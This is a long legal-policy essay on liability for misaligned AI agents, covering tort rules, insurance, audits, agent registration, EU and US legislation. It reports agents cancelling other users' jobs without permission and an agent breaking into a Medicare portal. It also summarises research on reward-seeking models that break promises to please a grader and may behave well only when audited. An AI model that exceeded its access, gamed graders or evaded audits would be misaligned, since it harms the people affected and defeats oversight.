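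In the clinic, agents had to get urgent patients seen in time and rebook the patients they displaced. When the medical details arrived over several calls, teams using GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 56.9% of the time, compared with 92.6% for the single agent. A patient who missed an appointment could hardly sue the other patients, who had only asked for help. The clinic would be a better defendant because it controls the calendar and the booking rules. With stricter booking instructions, Opus 5 teams improved from 70.5% to 95.3% across all the clinic scenarios and did better than the single agent. But Paliskara and colleagues point out that agents may also meet in places where nobody has the authority to impose such rules.

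Measuring only the group's result can hide harm to individuals. In the shared computing budget scenario, GPT and Qwen agents canceled or shrank other users' computing jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. A court would have to decide whether users whose computing jobs were canceled or shrunk have a claim even though the group did better.

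Some group harms come from agents behaving too much alike. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents chose between two services. Together the services could complete eight jobs if at least six agents asked the first and at least two asked the second. With two of the models tested, groups did much better when each agent received a different random number than when all nine received the same one. The agents chose each service at nearly the same overall rate in both cases. An audit of one agent at a time would have found almost no difference, so a claimant would need records from the whole group.

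### Whether no one intended the outcome

Both the refund agent and the Medicare agent behaved as if they were pursuing a goal, and the Medicare agent changed targets after its first attempt failed. This is consistent with the premise that no one intended the outcome, because a system's goal-directed behavior is not the same as a legal person's intent.

Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that intent in law has always been a tool for assigning responsibility rather than a description of someone's mental state. Courts infer it from conduct and attribute it to corporations, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay would therefore let courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, while holding the people and companies behind it responsible. They do not want AI systems to become legal persons, because nobody can meaningfully punish a system or collect damages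 from it.

Gervais and Nay propose five factors for deciding when to treat a system's conduct this way: its autonomy, its persistence toward a goal, whether its design makes people rely on it, how hard its behavior is to explain, and how risky the setting is. The Medicare agent scores high on autonomy and persistence, but nobody at the site relied on it. They also argue that a company that gives an agent a broad mandate should bear more of the risk. "Reduce refund costs" is a good example of one.

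Their evidence comes from two experiments. In 50 trials, an agent had to build server software while the researchers introduced errors. It sometimes gave up but never switched to a different goal. In 100 simulated negotiations over a software license, agents invented budget limits and other constraints that were not in their instructions. The negotiations are more relevant to misalignment because they show agents choosing harmful means to a permitted end, while the first experiment mostly shows an agent sticking to the goal its user gave it.

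Courts could also go too far in treating a system's conduct as intentional. If they automatically attributed the refund agent's apparent purpose to the retailer, they might punish it for a deliberate fraud that no employee had planned. Gervais and Nay try to avoid this by applying their factors separately in each area of law, so that conduct that is enough for civil liability doesn't necessarily prove a crime. Liability for effects avoids the problem more simply, because the claimant doesn't have to attribute a purpose to anyone.

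The people involved may still have intended more than they admit. Tort law can treat people as intending a harm if they knew their actions were substantially certain to cause it. The retailer may not know about the wrongful denials at first, but once an audit shows the 9% rate, the retailer knows that keeping the agent will produce about 375 of them a month. After that, it can't easily call them unintended, even if it would prefer a more accurate agent.

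The same reasoning is weaker for OpenAI. A company that runs agents billions of times can be nearly certain that one will do something harmful, but courts usually reserve this form of intent for harm to a particular person or a small group. Gervais and Nay suggest recklessness as a more realistic standard. A company is reckless if it knows of a serious and unjustified risk and goes ahead anyway. Each published incident makes it harder for developers to claim they did not know of the risk.

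Training can also give a system a goal that its developer never chose. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing code that passes only the known tests, although this behavior is still somewhat incoherent. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for a related tendency. They call a model reward-seeking if it acts on its beliefs about what its grader, the process that scores its answers, will reward.

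The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish a task. With an earlier version of OpenAI's o3, the copy taught that the grader rewarded finishing broke its promise 40% of the time, compared with 24% for the other copy. With a version from late in training, the rates were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

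These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the figures don't describe a product anyone could buy. They do show that a model can learn to act against what it believes its developer wants, without anyone deciding that it should. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the same team's shorter account, gives an example in which a user asked a late version for a random odd number. A stray note indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

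Reward-seeking would also weaken a defendant's evidence. A refund agent that detected an audit might decide the audited claims correctly but keep denying valid claims elsewhere, so a good audit result would not justify its use. The retailer could reduce this problem by choosing which claims to recheck only after the agent had decided them, so that the agent could not detect which ones would be audited.

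## Comparing other rules of liability without intent

A legislature that wanted to hold companies responsible for misaligned AI could use tort law instead of discrimination law. Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, already makes people pay for many harms they didn't intend. Four of its rules could apply to AI. They differ mainly in how much a victim has to prove and whether a careful defendant still has to pay.

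### Negligence

A victim must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and caused harm as a result. Judge Learned Hand put the test of reasonable care into algebra in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore. Hand reasoned that a defendant is careless if the burden of a precaution, *B*, is smaller than the probability of the harm times the size of the loss:

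*B* < *P* × *L*

If a precaution only reduces the risk, the useful comparison is between its cost and the expected harm it prevents.

Under negligence law, a defendant who took reasonable care owes nothing, however bad the harm. Colorado's abandoned duty of care would have worked much the same way. But following industry custom doesn't always count as reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held the owners of two tugs liable for failing to provide working radios, even though these were not yet standard on tugs. The radios would have warned the crews of a storm. A retailer likewise could not defend its refund agent just by showing that its competitors used the same one.

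A victim has to prove much more in a negligence case than in a disparate impact case. A Title VII plaintiff proves the effect, and the employer then has to justify the practice. A victim suing for negligence has to prove the effect and also show what the defendant should have done differently, which is hard for an outsider who doesn't know how a developer trained and tested its model. Negligence also rarely covers purely financial losses, so the customers who didn't get their refunds would have to rely on their contracts.

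### Defective design

Product liability lets a victim sue a manufacturer without a contract. For design defects, many American courts follow the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts, which requires the victim to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. This rule is close to negligence because a manufacturer can win by showing that its design was a sensible compromise, though people often call it strict liability.

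The test closely resembles the third step of a disparate impact claim. In both, the plaintiff points to something the defendant could have used instead, and the court compares the harm and performance of the two. Some of the differences favor the victim of a defective product:

- The alternative design can cost more or work less well if the gain in safety is worth it. Under Title VII, the alternative has to serve the employer's purpose about as well as the original.
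- A manufacturer can be liable for a design it never considered, whereas an employer must have refused the alternative.
- The Restatement doesn't require the victim to build a prototype if a qualified expert can explain the design. That would help plaintiffs who can't afford to train a rival model.

In a design defect case, the safer design must have been available when the manufacturer sold the product, whereas a Title VII plaintiff can present a better model years later.

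California's design-defect rule comes even closer to disparate impact. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a construction worker was hurt operating a machine that lifted lumber. The state's supreme court held that once a victim shows that a design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The court gave manufacturers this burden because they have most of the technical evidence, which is also true of AI developers.

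Design claims over AI face two problems. The first is that American courts have often treated software as a service rather than a product, although a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot app proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). The second is that a safer design may not exist. If nobody knows how to train an agent that never seeks reward at its users' expense, a victim can't point to a design that would have prevented the harm.

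### Dangerous activities

Some activities make a defendant liable even if it took every reasonable precaution. The rule goes back to *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), in which an English mill owner's new reservoir burst into old mine shafts and flooded a neighbor's coal mine. The House of Lords held the mill owner liable without finding that he had been careless. American courts apply a similar rule to activities such as blasting with explosives.

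The victim has to prove that the defendant carried on an abnormally dangerous activity and that it caused the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous. The defendant can argue that the victim was partly to blame, or that the harm had nothing to do with the danger. The defendant can't rely on its own care, the usefulness of the activity or the lack of a safer method. The claim therefore resembles the first step of a disparate impact case, but has no equivalent of the second and third steps, which consider whether the practice is justified and whether a less discriminatory alternative exists.

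Most of the argument is therefore about which activities qualify. Under the Restatement, an activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Whether an activity is in common use depends largely on how broadly the plaintiff defines it, as with the "particular employment practice" in Title VII. Chatbots are in common use, for example, but only a few companies train the most capable models. Neither the refund agent nor the Medicare breach would qualify, because neither caused physical harm.

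### An employer's liability for its agents

Under *respondeat superior*, an employer pays for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work. The victim has to prove that the employee committed a tort and was doing the employer's business at the time. Careful hiring and supervision do not excuse the employer. It can avoid liability if the employee was on a personal errand, and usually if the wrongdoer was an independent contractor.

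The doctrine doesn't apply directly to AI agents, because an agent that isn't a legal person can't commit a tort. A court would have to imagine a person doing the same thing. That comparison is easy for the Medicare breach, since a human researcher who broke into a government website would have broken the law. It helps less with refunds, because a clerk who misjudges a refund claim has usually committed no tort.

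Companies will find it hard to argue that an AI agent was acting on its own account. Air Canada made a similar argument after its website chatbot misinformed a customer, Jake Moffatt, about discounts for bereaved travelers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and held the airline liable for negligently giving false information.

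| Rule | What the victim proves | What excuses the defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | A practice caused a disparity | Business necessity, unless it refused a better alternative |
| Negligence | Careless conduct caused harm | Reasonable care |
| Defective design | A reasonable alternative design would have prevented harm | A design that was reasonably safe when sold |
| Dangerous activity | The activity caused the kind of harm that makes it dangerous | Very little, apart from the victim's own fault |
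| Employer's liability | An employee committed a tort at work | The employee was acting outside the job |

### Objective standards for agents without intentions

Many other laws require intent, knowledge or recklessness, and a company might avoid liability under them by having software do the work. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose objective standards to prevent this. A court would compare the conduct of the people who design and use an AI program with what a reasonable person would do. Where a law requires intent, the court would presume that the program intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions.

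Ayres and Balkin use defamation as one example. A newspaper that falsely accuses a public figure of a crime is liable only if it knew the story was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. A language model that generates a false criminal record has no such mental state, so a victim could never meet that test. Ayres and Balkin would treat the model as a defectively designed product. Its designers would have to take reasonable care in choosing training data, filtering outputs, testing the model and updating it. A warning that the model makes mistakes would not excuse careless design.

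Ayres and Balkin justify judging AI programs by objective standards by asking why the law ever requires proof of a guilty state of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court required such proof in prosecutions for online threats because people might otherwise censor themselves. As Ayres and Balkin argue, an AI program has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence, but its developer can be. A developer worried about negligence suits might make its model refuse to discuss any politician's alleged crimes, including real ones. Ayres and Balkin reply that listeners' interests don't justify a subjective standard for programs that have no intentions, but that doesn't really address how developers would react.

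The most useful principle here is that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a person with an AI agent. For example, a company that uses AI to manage clients' money would owe those clients the same very high standard of care as a human adviser would. Disparate impact law already follows this principle.

### A $2 million precaution

Suppose an AI system has a 5% chance each year of causing $100 million of harm. A precaution that costs $2 million a year would reduce the chance to 2%. The precaution prevents $3 million of expected harm, so it is worth taking. Whether the developer takes it depends on what it expects to pay:

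| | No precaution | Precaution, strict liability | Precaution, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer pays for all harm it is liable for | $5m | $4m | $2m |
| Victims trace one harm in three to the developer | $1.67m | $2.67m | $2m |
| The developer can pay only $40m | $2m | $2.8m | $2m |

A strictly liable developer that can pay in full will spend $2 million on a precaution that cuts the risk of a $100 million harm from 5% to 2%, because its total expected cost falls from $5 million to $4 million. If victims trace only one harm in three to the developer, it will not take the precaution, because its expected cost would rise from $1.67 million to $2.67 million. It will also decline if it has only $40 million, because its expected cost would rise from $2 million to $2.8 million.

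In general, a strictly liable developer takes a precaution that costs *c* when:

*t* × (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × min(*H*, *A*) > *c*

Here *t* is the share of harms that victims trace, *p*₀ is the chance of harm without the precaution, *p*₁ is the chance with it, *H* is the harm, and *A* is the most the developer can pay. With these figures, the developer must expect to pay an average of at least $67 million each time the harm happens.

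Negligence gives a stronger incentive if courts work perfectly, because a careful developer pays nothing for the harm that remains. An expected payment of just over $40 million is then enough to motivate the precaution. But victims must prove that the developer should have taken it, and if they succeed only half the time, the figure doubles to $80 million. Negligence also gives a developer little reason to adopt a precaution that no outsider knows about. That matters for misaligned AI, because the developer usually understands its system much better than a court does.

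A disparate impact rule would do worse on this measure if it kept Title VII's remedies. The developer would not have to pay compensation for most of the harm, so it could save $2 million a year by not taking the precaution until a court ordered it to.

### The argument for strict liability and its critics

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model bill that would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable. It argues that these companies could cause a catastrophe but face almost none of the accountability the law imposes on far less dangerous activities. Strict liability would give them a reason to make models safe before release. Victims could sue individually or as a class within six years of discovering an injury, and developers could not use contracts to make their customers cover the cost. Victims could also still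 sue for negligence and under product liability law.

A developer would still ignore any harm beyond what it could pay. To address this, law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) for strict liability and for extra damages when a smaller incident reveals a risk of a much larger one. Suppose the developer with $40 million also has a 50% chance each year of a minor incident with the same underlying cause, and the precaution cuts that chance to 20%. If a court adds $6 million in punitive damages for each minor incident, the developer's expected cost is $5 million without the precaution and $4 million with it, so it takes the precaution.

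The arithmetic is sound, but American law would have to change to allow such awards. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, so plaintiffs would again have to prove the defendant's state of mind. The U.S. Supreme Court has also limited how far punitive damages can exceed the harm done.

The main economic objection to strict liability is that it can stop useful systems. If the system in the example earns its developer $3 million a year, the developer will shut it down under strict liability, because the precaution and the remaining harm cost $4 million. That is the right result if nobody else benefits. But if users gain another $10 million that the developer can't charge for, society loses a system worth far more than the harm it does. Under negligence, the developer would keep the system running in both cases. Ayres and Balkin favor a negligence-based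 approach to defamation partly because it is flexible enough to avoid discouraging useful innovation.

Some legislators want to move in the opposite direction from strict liability. VentureBeat (2025) reports that Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would shield developers from lawsuits if they disclose how they train and specify their models. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would protect a developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report, unless the developer caused a critical harm intentionally or recklessly. A published protocol may be ineffective, and a victim of misaligned AI would again have to prove someone's state of mind.

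### Insurance, audits and prior approval

Compulsory insurance helps when a developer couldn't pay for the harm it causes. Suppose the developer must buy cover for the full $100 million. A fair premium would be $5 million a year without the precaution and $2 million with it. Since the precaution itself costs $2 million, the developer again compares $5 million with $4 million and takes the precaution. But this works only if the insurer can check whether the developer has taken it. If the insurer charges every developer the same premium, the developer saves $2 million by skipping the precaution. Insurance also doesn't solve the tracing problem, because the insurer pays only for harms that someone traces to the developer.

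An auditor can check for the precaution before any harm occurs. When victims trace one harm in three, the developer saves $1 million a year by skipping the precaution. If an annual audit has a 50% chance of catching the omission, a fine of more than $2 million removes that advantage, and even the developer with $40 million can pay it. This works only if the audits are real, and New York City's experience with audits of hiring tools is discouraging.

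Audits of frontier developers may soon become common. The advocacy group ARI (2026) published a coalition letter to the Senate that calls for mandatory, independent audits and for examining models before companies deploy them, whether internally or externally. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

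Prior approval goes further by requiring the precaution before anyone can use the system. It is the best option for irreversible harms because it doesn't depend on anyone suing afterwards. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a bill that would keep advanced systems off the market until they met safety criteria under a Department of Energy testing program. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require approval before release.

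The regulator has to know which precautions work, and nobody may know that about a misaligned system. Approval also takes time and money. The precaution in the example produces a net benefit of $1 million a year, so an approval process that cost more than that would not be worthwhile for this risk alone. Approval before public release also would not have covered the Medicare agent, which OpenAI was using internally.

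### Designing agents to obey the law

Liability deters only harms that a company expects to pay for. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could apply to "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their users but have no respect for law as such. If users had to pay for their agents' torts, a henchman would avoid the ones that people could easily detect and attribute, much as a drug smuggler obeys the speed limit. It would still break the law whenever that served its user.

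O'Keefe and colleagues propose putting legal duties on AI agents themselves and requiring developers to design agents that obey those duties, even when users instruct them otherwise. The agents would have duties but no rights, so they would not be legal persons. Developers would not have to translate statutes into code, because current models can read and reason about laws with some reliability. O'Keefe and colleagues don't expect perfect obedience to every law. They prioritize core parts of constitutional, criminal and tort law, and would let an agent take some legal risks.

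They present this as a complement to liability, mainly for settings where liability is weak. Their leading example is government, because legal immunities often protect officials and the state from lawsuits. In such settings, anyone who wanted to deploy an agent might first have to show that it follows the law.

An agent like this would have left the Medicare portal alone if its training had worked. But we can't assume the training would work, because the o3 experiments suggest that a model that understands the law won't necessarily follow it. Liability for effects would also still be necessary for harms that don't involve any single unlawful act. For example, a hiring agent could treat each applicant in an apparently lawful way and still produce a disparity that only shows up across thousands of decisions.

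### Agents with no one behind them

Every rule so far needs a defendant. Shruti Rajagopalan, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, considers cases without one in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*. The paper sorts AI agents into those that one firm builds and deploys, those with a separate but known developer and deployer, and those with no identifiable developer or deployer. It tests agency law, product liability, enterprise liability, negligence and strict liability on each group. All five fail for the last group because there is no one to hold responsible, and disparate impact would fail for the same reason.

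Making the agent a legal person would not help much. Rajagopalan points out that the law has recognized nonhuman persons for two thousand years, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, but always through human officeholders whom a court could question, punish or replace. An agent without such an officeholder may have no assets to pay damages and no one to turn it off. Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, quotes Rajagopalan's reason, that "only humans respond to the incentives the law creates".

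Rajagopalan proposes a system modeled on the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and trucking companies. Agents would need registration, identification, verification, proof that someone can pay for harm, and records that trace them throughout their lifetime, and authorities could suspend them. In the incentive calculation, traceability raises the share of harms that victims can trace, and proof of financial responsibility raises the amount they can collect. Kevin Werbach's related proposal in *Agents, Inc* would offer limited liability as a reward for registering an agent and let courts remove that protection in cases of abuse.

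Registration is weakest against owners who plan to misuse an agent, because they will try to avoid leaving a name. The scheme would therefore depend on banks, websites and cloud companies refusing to deal with unregistered agents, which would also burden people with harmless ones.

### The new EU directive

EU countries have until December 9, 2026, to write a new Product Liability Directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The directive entered into force in December 2024, but it covers only products that companies place on the EU market or put into service after December 9, 2026 (Product Law Perspective, 2026). The 1985 rules continue to cover earlier products unless a substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones. Companies often update AI systems, so lawyers will probably argue about which updates bring a system under the new rules.

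The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. Reed Smith highlights rebuttable presumptions that help claimants. For example, a court can presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. These presumptions would help with two of the problems that plaintiffs face in *Mobley*, because they give companies a reason to hand over evidence and make opaque systems easier to challenge.

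Companies can't exclude this liability by contract, and failing to provide security updates can itself make a product defective, according to a separate summary by Reed Smith. Victims must always be able to sue a business inside the EU, even if the manufacturer is elsewhere, which EUbusiness describes as a response to the growing number of imported products. According to Cuatrecasas' *New directive on liability for defective products*, victims have three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The right to damages normally expires ten years after the product went on the market.

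The directive still leaves large gaps for AI. It compensates people for death, injury, property damage and lost data, but according to its preamble, purely financial loss and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. Customers who didn't get their refunds and applicants whom a biased model rejected must therefore sue under another law. A company can also usually avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers of misaligned systems may well use this defense.

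In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second measure, the AI Liability Directive, to help with some claims outside product liability. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused a system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The law firm Taylor Wessing considers the new product rules even more important as a result.

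The debate has continued since the withdrawal. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for liability legislation after recent incidents with AI agents, including harm during testing and before commercial deployment. The Product Liability Directive is poorly suited to harm during testing, because a company that is only testing an agent may not have put a product on the market or into service.

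### Proposals in Congress

Victims in the United States still depend mainly on state tort law. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal product liability claim. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), from Hawley's office, compares AI to a defective toy car, for which parents can sue the maker. The bill's text, in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, has separate sections on developers and deployers, which would avoid some of the difficulty of deciding whether a vendor is an employer's agent. The Future of Life Institute has drafted a similar bill for states that would let courts hold several companies jointly liable for the same harm.

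Two proposals from late 2026 focus on people who never agreed to use the AI system that harmed them. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for these third parties to sue developers. According to Hashim and colleagues, the discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That draft has two Democratic sponsors and one Republican.

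The SAFE AI Act's wording is unusually close to the problem of misaligned AI because it starts from an outcome no one intended. It seems to fit the Medicare breach well, since the agency that ran the site was a third party and nobody had told the agent to break in. The refund case would be harder, because the developer could argue that denying valid claims followed from the retailer's own instruction, so the retailer should pay. Allowing reasonable care as a defense would also matter a great deal, because it would move the rule from strict liability toward negligence.

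The bill would combine liability with most of the other tools. Government evaluators would test models before internal or external use, and the Commerce Secretary could block dangerous ones. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would also impose civil penalties and leave states free to adopt stronger protections. If Congress passed the bill, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.
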